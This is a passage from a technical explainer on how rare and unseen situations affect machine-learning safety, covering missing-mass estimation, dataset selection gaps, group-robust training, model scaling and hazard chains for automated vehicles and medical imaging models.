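The average value of f₁/N is the sum of p(1 − p)^(N−1) over all kinds, while the average unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)^N. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average, and *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) reports that this bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Random error matters more. The same paper puts the expected squared error at no more than about 0.62/N, which for 1,000 objects allows a typical error of up to 2.5 percentage points, so the company's 4 percent is better read as "a few percent".

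The estimate doesn't identify the missing objects, and it counts a paper cup the same as a concrete block. Like the count of under-represented scenes, it also depends on how finely the company sorts the objects it finds. Putting the ladder and the mattress together under "household goods" lowers the estimate.

The same arithmetic applies to text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They expect a language model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after its initial training if 20 percent of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once. Birthdays suit the method because they follow no pattern, so knowing one person's doesn't help predict anyone else's. For driving, the unseen share is not an error rate, because a vehicle may cope with a road scene it has never recorded if the scene resembles others.

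A medical example shows how the method can go wrong. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) extend the Good–Turing idea to cover situations with too few examples as well as those with none. They applied it to 275 admissions from the MIMIC-IV hospital database, sorting patients by diagnosis code, and report that about 95 percent of future cases fall in categories with fewer than five examples. They found the same percentage in data from wrist-worn motion sensors and take the match as evidence of a general property of machine learning.

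Pal and colleagues' calculation doesn't support this, because it treats the frequencies in the sample as the true ones. That gives every unseen diagnosis a probability of zero, whereas Good–Turing is meant to estimate the probability of the unseen. The 95 percent therefore means only that about 261 of the 275 admissions had a diagnosis code that occurred fewer than five times in the sample, as one would expect when so few patients are spread over so many codes. The match with the sensor data is also weak evidence, because Pal and colleagues divided the movements into finer categories for this comparison, which raises the figure.

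### Gaps left by selection

Suppose someone studies the lottery by collecting tickets from the bin outside a shop. People throw away losing tickets and cash in winning ones, so even a billion of the discarded tickets would include no top prize. The absence formula still applies, but p has to be the frequency of a situation among the things people collect, which can be zero even if the situation happens every week.

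A scene can be missing from the raw data, or it can be lost between the raw data and the model. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024) distinguishes whether driving data contain everything relevant in the operational design domain from whether the scenarios extracted from the data describe everything relevant in them. Decisions about where, when and in what conditions to drive affect what the raw data contain. Recording triggers, filters and labels determine how much of the raw data reaches the model.

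Most of the scenes in Waymo's public set come from three cities, and the remaining cities appear only in the part reserved for testing. Datasets can be just as uneven across times of day. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) introduces the KITScenes LongTail dataset, which contains a thousand nine-second driving scenes, chosen partly for bad weather, accidents and closed roads. To decide what else was rare, its creators ranked situations by frequency, using the older nuScenes dataset as a reference, and selected those outside the most common 80 percent. Daytime recordings made up 88 percent of the scenarios, so night driving counted as long-tail data, even though night comes every day and only recordings of it were rare. Using one dataset to define rarity for another carries over the habits of the people who recorded the first.

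Some situations are missing because they are too dangerous to stage. No responsible company asks a person to kneel on an icy road in front of a moving car. The National Academies note that developers often turn to simulation because real data on rare but dangerous scenarios is hard to collect. Cautious scheduling also leaves gaps. If test drivers stay in when the roads freeze, the dataset will lack both icy roads and the hazards that often accompany them, such as skidding cars and people who walk in the roadway because the pavement is slippery.

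Military data also lacks examples of equipment faults. Nagy reports that developers who collect data from live events struggle to find or create realistic examples of missing inputs, such as those caused by a failed sensor or a broken communication link. In his test system, software filtered out readings beyond the expected limits and passed no value to the model. He therefore wants training data to include such blanks, along with backup information the model can use instead. But he also recommends including at least as many examples of normal inputs as of backups, and that developers justify any exception. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, but it deliberately keeps faults scarce in the data.

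A vehicle fleet records too much video for people to watch, so developers use automatic rules to decide which clips to keep. For *nuReasoning* (2026), a dataset of unusual driving scenes, the developers cut driving logs into 30-second clips and had a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score each one using front-camera images taken once a second. A clip counted as valuable only if something unusual clearly changed the vehicle's behaviour, such as by making it brake, swerve or hesitate.

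The rule filters out clips in which something odd stands harmlessly on the pavement, but it can also filter out the most dangerous ones. If software is driving and fails to detect a person kneeling at the edge of the lane, the car neither brakes nor swerves. The clip then gets a low score because the unusual element seems to have made no difference. The sampling also misses some situations. A child who is visible between two parked cars for half a second may appear in none of the sampled images, and a cyclist coming up from behind never appears in the front camera.

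Schallau and colleagues discarded every segment with ten or fewer snapshots as too short to analyse. This filter is reasonable for most purposes, but it disproportionately removes data from short stretches of road that a car crosses quickly, and some lane sections on their maps were only 4 metres long.

Filters for text can be blunter. When Google researchers built C4, a collection of web pages for training language models, they left out every page that contained a word from a list of obscenities. This excluded sexual health advice that used those words, along with pornography. They also left out pages with a curly bracket, as a sign of program code, and kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that occurred more than once. Such deduplication stops common passages from dominating the collection, but it removes the counts that Good–Turing estimation needs. A safety warning that appeared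 on 10,000 pages now appears once, the same as a remark that only one person ever made. With images, software that removes near-copies may discard a frame with a small figure on the road because it differs from the empty frame before it by only a few pixels.

Labeling can remove what made an example unusual, even if the example stays in the dataset. For their hospital analysis, Pal and colleagues kept only the first diagnosis code of each admission and shortened it to four characters. A patient admitted with heart failure who also has a rare blood disorder would count only as a heart failure patient, so the combination would be missing from the data.

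Labels can also mark examples for removal. PAMAP2, a public dataset of people wearing motion sensors, labels activities such as walking and gives transient movements a separate code. Its documentation tells users to discard the transient data, and Pal and colleagues did so. A device trained on the remaining data would have no examples of the moments between activities, even though its wearer switches activities many times a day.

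### What more data of the same kind can do

The table shows how selection affects the probability that a fleet's dataset contains no example of the icy-road combination, again assuming that the combination occurs in 1 scene in 100 million. The first fleet drives in all conditions. The second keeps its cars off the road on 99 icy days out of 100, which cuts the frequency of the combination in its recordings to about 1 in 10 billion. The third never drives on ice.

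| Scenes collected | Drives in all conditions | Stays in on 99 of 100 icy days | Never drives on ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 90% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 100 million | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 billion | under 0.01% | 90% | 100% |
| 10 billion | practically 0% | 37% | 100% |

The cautious fleet needs a hundred times as much data as the unrestricted fleet to have the same chance of recording the combination. Recording more data doesn't help the third fleet. Likewise, a university hospital that doubles its archive of scans may still have hardly any from rural patients.

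Developers can't detect this kind of gap from statistics calculated from the dataset. If the company with the 1,000 road objects collected them all in a desert, its estimate of 4 percent applies to desert roads, and the share of unfamiliar objects near a port or a forest could be many times higher. Pal and colleagues' mathematics assumes that the collected examples come from the same distribution as the situations in use. Selection breaks that assumption, which weakens the advantage they see in calculating their measure entirely before a system goes into use.

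Estimates of a dataset's completeness have the same limitation. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) describes how coverage of recorded traffic grows as researchers add scenarios, and fits a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. For inD, a public dataset of real traffic, the fitted curve puts coverage at 81.52 percent, measured by the speeds at which road users enter and leave the scene. The level at which the curve flattens is inferred from the recordings, so a manoeuvre that never happens at the recording sites doesn't lower the percentage, however common it is elsewhere.

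Combining datasets helps only to the extent that their makers collected different things. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) merged 14 widely used driving datasets with written descriptions into a collection of questions and answers on the order of a million entries, and still found too little long-tail data. Rare terms included "ship" and "geese", but also "police officer", although police officers are a common sight in cities. The count alone doesn't show whether the cars met few officers or the annotators wrote "pedestrian" when they saw one. To get more unusual scenes, the paper added Waymo's dataset, whose creators had searched millions of miles of driving logs for them.

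## What a trained model does with rare inputs

A rare scene in the training data can have little effect on the model, because training lowers the average error over the whole dataset. A scene that makes up a thousandth of the dataset has only a thousandth of the weight in that average.

### The frequency-weighted loss

Suppose engineers divide the examples for a pedestrian detector into groups, such as people standing, cycling or kneeling. Training searches for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss

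L(θ) = Σ p_g · L_g(θ)

where the sum runs over all groups g, p_g is the group's share of the data, and L_g(θ) is the average loss on that group's examples.

Suppose kneeling people make up 0.1 percent of the examples, and a detector misses all of them but has an error rate of 2 percent on everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 100 = 2.098 percent. If engineers reduced the error rate for kneeling people to 2 percent, the overall rate would also fall to 2 percent. They could get about the same overall rate by reducing the error rate for everyone else to 1.9 percent while still missing every kneeling person.

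At each small step, the training algorithm calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would alter the average loss, and moves the parameters in the direction that lowers it. The gradient weights each group of examples by its share of the training data. If one example in 1,000 shows a kneeling person, a change that helps with those examples but hurts with the rest lowers the average loss only if it helps each kneeling example more than 999 times as much as it hurts each of the others.

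According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to reach a low overall error rate by doing worse on rare cases in exchange for doing better on common ones. But this trade-off arises only when fitting one group makes it harder to fit the other, and a large network may be able to fit every training example at once.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this by pasting photographs of birds onto new backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network classified all the training images correctly, including those 56. On new images it was right 97.3 percent of the time on average, but only 60.0 percent of the time on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The result was similar for a network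 trained to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where few of the blond people were men. Its accuracy was 94.8 percent on average but 41.1 percent in the worst group.

The trade-off appeared when Sagawa and colleagues put a strong penalty on large parameter values, so that the network could no longer fit every training example. Average accuracy on new bird images hardly changed, at 95.7 percent, but accuracy in the worst group fell to 35.7 percent on the training images and 21.3 percent on new ones. So a restricted model fits the rare training examples poorly, while a large one fits them but may still get new examples of the same kind wrong.

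### Memorising a single example

Some rare examples do help with new ones. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, measures how far a model has memorised the label of a training example as

P(right label after training with the example) − P(right label after training without it)

where P is the probability over repeated training runs. An ordinary photograph of a bus scores near 0, because the other buses in the data are enough for the model to label it correctly. A photograph of a bus lying on its roof scores near 1 if the model gets it right only after training on that photograph.

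Feldman treats each class as a mixture of many subpopulations, and assumes that a model may do badly on a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one member. In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. A few of these single examples are outliers that will hardly ever recur. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of about 1/n, which are common enough to affect the model's error on new data. No algorithm can tell from a single example which kind it is, so an algorithm has to memorise both kinds to achieve the lowest expected error.

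Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 training examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the training examples are the only ones from their subpopulation. By the Good–Turing estimate, about 17 percent of new examples will also come from subpopulations missing from the training data. If there are ten equally common labels, a guess on one of these new examples is right one time in ten, so even the best algorithm has an error rate of about 15 percent. An algorithm that fails to fit the training examples that are alone in their subpopulation has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher.

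To test the theory, Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 percent of a dataset, and compared those that had trained on a given image with those that hadn't. In CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, they found 888 test images whose accuracy depended strongly on particular memorised training images, and for 774 of them it depended on just one. Removing the influential training images lowered accuracy on the whole test set only from 76.1 to 73.5 percent, but on the 888 images it fell from 72.1 to 45.4 percent. Some of the influential training images were near-duplicates of the test images they affected, which makes memorisation look more useful than it would be on the road. Feldman and Zhang report that these were mostly the pairs with the strongest influence, and that more than 80 percent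 of the pairs had a weaker influence.

The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cites similar support from work on text, but says it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) goes further than Feldman and argues that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

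One image of a person kneeling on a road may improve detection in similar scenes, but it can do harm if an annotator labelled the person "debris". If the training data contains no other image of this kind, the model memorises the mistake. The same error has little effect among thousands of similar images, because the model learns the correct label from the rest.

Feldman and Zhang also warn that methods which limit memorisation, such as compressing a model or protecting the privacy of people in the data, are likely to harm under-represented groups the most. If a carmaker compresses a network to fit a vehicle's computer, the network could lose much of what it learned from single examples while its average score barely changes.

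### The curse of rarity

The events that matter most for safety may be far rarer than one example in 50,000. Liu and Feng (2024) argue in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* that such events are hard to learn from even when they are in the data, because ordinary examples far outnumber them.

Training algorithms usually estimate the gradient at each step from a small batch of examples, often a few hundred, rather than calculating it from the whole dataset. If one example in a million is safety-critical, a batch of 256 contains such an example about once in 3,900 steps. In the other steps, ordinary examples still change the parameters, though they may carry no information about the critical event.

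In a simplified case, each ordinary example pushes one parameter up or down by 1 unit at random, and each critical example pushes it up by 1 unit. If one example in a million is critical, the average push is a millionth of a unit upwards. Averaging n examples leaves a random error of about 1/√n, so it takes about a trillion examples for the error to become as small as the average push. If engineers could set the pushes from ordinary examples to zero, about a million examples would be enough.

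Liu and Feng prove more generally that if a share ρ of the examples is critical, the variance of the gradient estimate from all the data is at least 1/ρ times the variance of an estimate that ignores the ordinary examples. If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large.

The proof depends on two assumptions. The first is that ordinary examples contribute nothing to the gradient on average. This suits the task Liu and Feng had worked on, training simulated cars to challenge a vehicle under test, because uneventful traffic contains no information about dangerous manoeuvres. It suits a pedestrian detector less well, because thousands of examples of people standing at dusk may help it detect someone kneeling. The second assumption is that ordinary and critical examples produce gradients of similar size. Liu and Feng expect this to be roughly true at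 the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, once the network handles ordinary scenes well, those scenes produce only small gradients, so the noise should shrink. The factor of a million is therefore better read as describing early training in an unfavourable case.

Their other argument, which doesn't depend on these assumptions, is that a system produces fewer failures to learn from as it becomes safer. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, cites a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles from Californian test reports. A disengagement is a moment when the automated system stops driving and a person takes over. At that rate, a fleet collects 200 disengagements in 10 million miles. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the fleet must drive 100 million miles to collect the next 200. Fatal crashes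 are far rarer, at about one per 100 million miles for human drivers.

Collecting only crashes wouldn't solve this. According to the earlier version, training also needs near misses, in which the vehicle faced the same kind of danger but avoided a collision, because the algorithm has to compare successful responses with failed ones. Engineers also have to decide where the critical part of a crash recording begins, since much of the drive may have been uneventful.

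Liu and Feng say that it makes no essential difference to this problem whether the distribution of dangerous events has a heavy tail. That is right for a single known event, because its rarity alone determines how noisy its gradient is. The tail still matters for a fleet, because it determines how many other dangerous situations the fleet could encounter. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (2026) still cites the curse of rarity to illustrate a major obstacle to fully autonomous driving.

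### Why confidence can stay high

A model that has learned little about an input may still give a confident answer. Three of Koopman's earlier examples show different ways this can happen: the damp road between the dry and wet clusters of training data, the flooded road far outside both, and the stop sign in a road worker's hand, which combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

The two road surfaces need only a very small model. Suppose it measures wetness x on a scale where the dry roads in the training data are at 0 and the wet ones at 1, and calculates

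P(wet) = 1 / (1 + e^(−20(x − 0.5)))

The boundary between the two answers is at 0.5, and 20 sets how steeply the probability changes there. Training tends to produce steep curves because, once the two clusters are well apart, making the curve steeper always lowers the loss slightly.

| Road | Wetness x | Probability of "wet" |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, as in training | 0 | 0.00005 |
| Slightly damp | 0.3 | 0.02 |
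| Very damp | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| Wet, as in training | 1 | 0.99995 |
| Flooded | 3 | practically 1 |

The model assigns its answer a probability of about 98 percent for both damp roads, although its training data included no damp roads. It would fit that data almost as well with the boundary at 0.4 or 0.6, so its answer for a road close to the middle is arbitrary. Its answer for the flooded road gets a higher probability than its answer for any road in the training data, because the probability keeps rising with distance from the boundary. Neither available answer is that the car can't drive through. A real network has many more inputs and a more complicated boundary, but classifiers commonly turn scores into probabilities in much the same way, and the probabilities of the available answers have to add up to 1 even if none of them is right.

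The stop sign is different because nothing about it looks unusual. A network that detects a sign, a pole and a person detects the same three things whether a pedestrian is touching a fixed pole or a worker is holding a loose one, but the car has to respond differently in each case.

The National Academies call deep learning systems "lazy" because they represent only the aspects of an image that their training task required. If every stop sign in the data stood in the ground, the network never had to represent whether a pole was fixed. It therefore represents a fixed stop sign and one held by a road worker almost identically, and gives both the same answer with the same confidence. A car relying on that answer stops at the worker's sign, waits for a gap in traffic and drives into the roadworks.

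Koopman lists clues that could distinguish the scenes, such as high-visibility clothing, a pole whose base rests on the road surface, visible construction, or a detailed map of permanent signs. Each can fail. For example, the construction may be around a corner, and the map may be missing or wrong. Koopman also asks whether, when a student wears a T-shirt printed with a large stop sign, the sign detection might override the pedestrian detection.

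Engineers often rely on low confidence to trigger a slowdown or a call for help. In all three cases, the model can be wrong with high confidence and so trigger neither.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

A model can also perform badly on a subgroup that nobody knows exists. For example, radiologists may give every cancer in a set of scans the same label, even though the cancers look quite different and vary in how dangerous they are. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) call such unlabelled subgroups "hidden stratification" in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*.

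One study examined a network trained on a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays to recognise pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, among other tasks. Doctors commonly treat a pneumothorax with a drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewed the network's errors and found that many of the pneumothorax cases it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then divided the pneumothorax cases in the test set into those with a drain and those without.

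The usual score for such a model is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The network scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with drains made up 80 percent of the pneumothorax cases, so they dominated the overall score. They had already been treated and were in much less danger. The network did worst on untreated cases, which can be fatal.

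The same paper reports on a hip fracture model with an AUC of 0.994, which detected 98.1 percent of 643 fractures. It detected 91.1 percent of cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0 percent of fractures that were hard to see. The 81 cervical fractures made up only 13 percent of the total, but these rates imply that they accounted for about 7 of the 12 misses. With numbers this small, a few different patients could change the percentages noticeably.

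Models don't always do badly on rare subgroups. In a third dataset, of bone and joint X-rays, metal hardware such as screws and plates appeared in only 11 percent of the abnormal images, yet the model scored 0.98 on them, against 0.91 overall. It scored 0.76 on images showing degenerative joint disease, which made up 43 percent of the abnormal images. Metal is easy to see, while joint disease is subtle and the original labels had missed 40 percent of it. To find the subgroups a model handles badly, engineers therefore have to consider how distinctive each one looks and how reliable its labels are, as well as how many examples it has.

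Recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that sorting errors by recorded attributes, such as a patient's sex or age, can't reveal a weakness caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal. Software can instead look for clusters of similar images inside the network, but the images in a weak subgroup may never form a cluster, because training encourages a network to ignore differences that don't help with its task.

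### Reweighting and group-robust training

If the groups are known, the obvious reply to the frequency-weighted loss is to change the weights. Under reweighting, each group counts in inverse proportion to its share, so 56 waterbirds on land count as much in total as thousands of landbirds on land. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

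minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ)

The algorithm that Sagawa and colleagues developed keeps a weight for each group and raises the weights of groups with high losses during training. They compared both methods with ordinary training on the bird images, the celebrity photographs and a set of sentence pairs, for which the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from or contradicted the other. In the sentence data, words such as "never" usually went with a contradiction, and the rarest group was sentences that contained such a word but followed from the other sentence.

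| Data | Rarest group's share | Ordinary training: average / worst group | Reweighting: average / worst group | Group DRO: average / worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 1 in 86 | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| Hair colour | 1 in 117 | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 1 in 136 | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

(The results for ordinary training differ slightly from those given earlier because Sagawa and colleagues tried more settings for this comparison.)

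Group DRO raised the worst group's accuracy by 11 to 41 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. A developer of a safety system would usually accept that trade-off. Reweighting did nearly as well on images but slightly lowered the worst group's accuracy on the sentence pairs, apparently because it overemphasised the rarest group.

Group DRO worked well only when the researchers kept the network from fitting its training data perfectly, either by strongly penalising large parameters or by stopping training early. Without such a restriction, every group's training loss falls close to zero, so group DRO has almost no loss left to reduce in the worst group. On the hair-colour data, unrestricted group DRO scored 41.1 percent in the worst group, the same as ordinary training.

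The method also needs a group label for every training example, which a developer can't supply for a group nobody has noticed. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes this point about medical imaging, where the failures that matter to patients don't always match the information hospitals record. Some newer methods, including *ProME* (2026), train without group labels, but *ProME* still uses labelled groups in the validation set to choose between models.

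Known groups bring difficulties too. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that if one group has many wrong labels, its loss stays high and the algorithm may overfit to the errors. The members of a rare group can also change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports that the worst-group accuracy of an existing method called PDE dropped by about 34.7 percent when the make-up of the minority group was altered between training and testing. The paper proposes a competing method that held up better, so there was an incentive to look for such a weakness. But rare groups do change in the real world; for example, a detector trained on kneeling adults may encounter a kneeling child.

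Even the rarest groups in the table, at about 1 example in 100, are far more common than dangerous events on the road. Liu and Feng say that the imbalance in safety-critical perception is often more than a million to one, and that existing rebalancing methods usually handle less than a thousand to one. At a million to one, a dataset of 10 million images contains about ten critical images. Equal weighting would make each of them count as much as a million ordinary images, and the model could satisfy the objective by memorising all ten. Neither method helps with a group that has no examples.

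### Whether larger models have closed the gap

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Foundation models, which developers train on very large general datasets and then apply to many tasks, might handle rare inputs better because they have more parameters and their training data includes more rare cases.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested this on 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. One of the tests, UrbanCars, uses composite images of a car, a background and another object. City cars usually appear on city streets with objects such as traffic lights, and country cars in rural scenes with objects such as cows. The hard groups break this pattern, for example with a pickup truck beside a traffic light on a city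 street. Like the worker's stop sign, these images combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way.

Sarridis and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between model size and accuracy, which is 1 if larger models always do better and 0 if size makes no consistent difference. The correlation was 0.68 on ImageNet, a general test of object recognition, but 0.48 for the worst group in the hair-colour test and 0.05 for the worst group in UrbanCars. Three models that scored between 83 and 85 percent on ImageNet scored 86, 74 and 31 percent on the worst UrbanCars group, so a developer who picked a model by its ImageNet score could end up with any of the three.

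In 26 comparisons where only model size changed, the larger model did better on ImageNet 25 times. On the worst UrbanCars group, the larger model did better 12 times and worse 13 times. The average change on that group was a loss of 4.2 points, but because the results are so evenly split, they are stronger evidence that size brings no reliable gain than that it does harm.

The training data made more difference. The amount of data had a correlation of 0.41 with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Models trained on a carefully filtered collection of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7 percent, against 54.1 percent for models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. Because the two averages cover different sets of models, they don't support Sarridis and colleagues' claim that curation alone explains the gap. However, filtered data also did better in their comparisons of models with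 the same design. None of the tests used driving video, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems, so the results don't establish how well the newest models in vehicles handle rare scenes.

There is more evidence for language models, mostly about rare facts. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, finds that improvements tend to concentrate on frequent facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites earlier studies in which larger models still had significant gaps between common and rare knowledge.

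Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured how size and frequency work together. They asked 38 language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50, and used software to check whether the 8,913 references they got were real. Each reference received a score between 0 and 1. For the 16 models in the main analysis, they fitted the formula

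quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in the road example. Size and frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores. In one family of models, Meta's Llama, ten times as many parameters raised the score by about 0.22. Across families, ten times as many publications raised it by about 0.08.

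The formula implies that a larger model improves on both common and rare topics, but the gap between them closes only when models are large. The table treats the two increases as the slopes at the middle of the curve and compares a common topic that starts at 0.50 with a rare one that has 10,000 times fewer publications.

| Model size | Common topic | Rare topic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting size | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
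| 10 times larger | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| 100 times larger | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 times larger | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.13 |

The gap shrinks only once performance on the common topic has little room left to improve. These figures are rough because the slopes come from different sets of models. A topic with many publications also has more facts to learn, so its publication count only approximates how often the model encountered any one of them.

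When a language model hasn't learned a rare fact, it often produces something plausible instead. *RPDR* (2026) notes that models tend to mix up rare facts with more popular ones. A doctor who asks about a rare disease may get an answer that fits a common disease with similar symptoms, with no sign in the wording that it is about the wrong disease.

The newest models may have stored rare facts that they fail to recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) compared facts from little-read and popular Wikipedia pages, and measured separately whether a model had encoded a fact and whether it could recall it when asked directly. Frontier models had encoded the rare facts at close to the same rate as the popular ones, but recalled them less reliably. The paper concludes that further progress will probably require better recall as well as larger models.

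## How a wrong output becomes a mishap

A model's wrong output leads to a mishap only if the rest of the system acts on it, the action is dangerous in that place at that moment, and nobody corrects it in time. Engineers can therefore reduce mishap risk by making the model fail less often or by making its failures less harmful.

### From a road sign to a collision

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), has a term for each step in this chain. In one of its examples, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead. The table follows that example to a collision, adding a lorry behind the car.

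| Link | In the example | One way to break the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering condition: the feature of the scene that sets off the failure | A sign that looks to the sensor like a vehicle in the lane | Keep the system off roads with such signs |
| Functional insufficiency: a weakness in the specification or the performance | The classifier can't tell this sign from a vehicle | Train it on more signs |
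| Output insufficiency: the wrong output of one component | "Vehicle ahead" | Compare the output with a second sensor |
| Hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle | The car brakes hard on an open road | Limit the braking unless the sensors agree |
| Hazardous event: the behaviour occurs where it can do harm | A lorry is following closely | Brake more gently when a vehicle is close behind |
| Harm | The lorry hits the car because neither driver reacts in time | Let the driver override the brakes; fit better seat belts |

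On an empty road, the same wrong output costs only some wear on the brakes.

Some mishaps require two weaknesses at once. ISO gives the example of a car that steers itself on highways while the driver supervises and a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. Harm occurs only if the car takes a wrong path, the driver is inattentive, and the camera fails to detect the inattention.

Suppose the car takes a wrong path once in 100,000 miles, the driver is inattentive 5 percent of the time, and the camera misses 1 inattentive driver in 50. If these events are independent, a wrong path goes uncorrected once in 100 million miles. But low sun might cause the steering errors and dazzle the cabin camera. If every wrong path occurs in low sun, and the camera misses half of all inattentive drivers in those conditions, a wrong path goes uncorrected once in 4 million miles. Multiplying the average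 failure rates would make this system look 25 times safer than it is.

### Accurate outputs can be hazardous

*Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020) compares a model's output with three limits. The accuracy bound is how close the output must be to the right answer to count as accurate. The requirement is the largest error the specification allows, and the safety threshold is the point beyond which the output can put the system in a hazardous state.

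A model's accuracy bound, its requirement and the safety threshold can differ. Suppose a lane-keeping model overestimates its distance from the lane edge. The accuracy bound for this error is 10 centimetres and the requirement is 30 centimetres. The safety threshold is 50 centimetres in an ordinary lane but only 5 centimetres in a narrow lane through roadworks.

| Error | Accurate? | Meets the requirement? | Ordinary lane | Narrow lane |
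|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cm | Yes | Yes | Safe | Safe |
| 8 cm | Yes | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 20 cm | No | Yes | Safe | Unsafe |
| 40 cm | No | No | Safe | Unsafe |
| 60 cm | No | No | Unsafe | Unsafe |

Whether a model's error is dangerous depends on the width of the lane as well as the size of the error. An error of 40 centimetres fails the model's requirement but leaves the car safely within an ordinary lane, whereas an error of 8 centimetres is dangerous in a narrow lane even though it counts as accurate.

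Smith and colleagues sort hazardous outputs into four "hazard contribution modes", based on whether the performance was expected and whether the output is accurate or contains an error. Performance is "expected" if it matches what developers specified and saw during validation, and "unexpected" if it emerges only in operation.

| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A car measures its distance from lane markings correctly, but roadworks crews have removed those markings | Small errors from the sensors and their placement make the lane edge seem farther away than it is, and the car drifts out of its lane |
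| **Unexpected** | A drone avoids a collision by banking left, where the rules of the air require a right turn | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background, and the car doesn't brake |

Removed lane markings often leave traces on the road. If the training data contained no such roads, the model may mistake the traces for current markings, even if it locates them and measures the distance to them correctly. The car then follows a lane that no longer exists and may cross into an adjacent lane.

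The output counts as accurate only because the developers defined the right answer as the position of the markings. If annotators had labelled only the markings currently in force, the same output would be an error. A failure's mode can therefore depend on how the developers defined the right answer.

The drone learned to avoid collisions through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the actions that earn the highest numerical reward. Banking left is a legitimate way to avoid many collisions, so the software may learn it as the best action. But when two aircraft meet head-on at short range, the rules require both to bank right. If the drone banks left while the other pilot banks right, both aircraft move to the same side and may still collide.

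In both examples, making the model more accurate by its own measure wouldn't help. Checking for low confidence might not help either, and a second lane detector with a different design could also detect the old markings. The car needs another kind of information, such as the positions of traffic cones and other vehicles, and the drone needs a rule about right of way.

Smith and colleagues focus mainly on preventing the expected modes, for example by adding known dangerous conditions to the training data and penalising the model for mishandling them. They expect that handling the unexpected modes will depend more on detecting failures in operation and recovering from them. The boundary between expected and unexpected modes isn't sharp. They class the removed markings as expected performance, even though the developers left such markings out of the data, because the expected modes include dangers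 that a safety analysis had identified but the developers hadn't provided for. A team that had never thought of removed markings could class the same failure as unexpected. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the causes overlap and that their scheme isn't complete.

### Adding up the risk

To compare failures in different situations, engineers can write the risk per encounter as a sum:

R = Σ fᵢ · qᵢ · hᵢ · sᵢ

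The sum runs over all situations i, and the terms have these meanings:

- fᵢ is the share of encounters in which the situation occurs.
- qᵢ is the probability that the system fails in that situation.
- hᵢ is the probability that a failure there causes harm.
- sᵢ is the severity of the harm.

"Failure" has to mean an output that makes the system behave wrongly, even if the output is accurate. Otherwise the sum would leave out the case of the removed lane markings.

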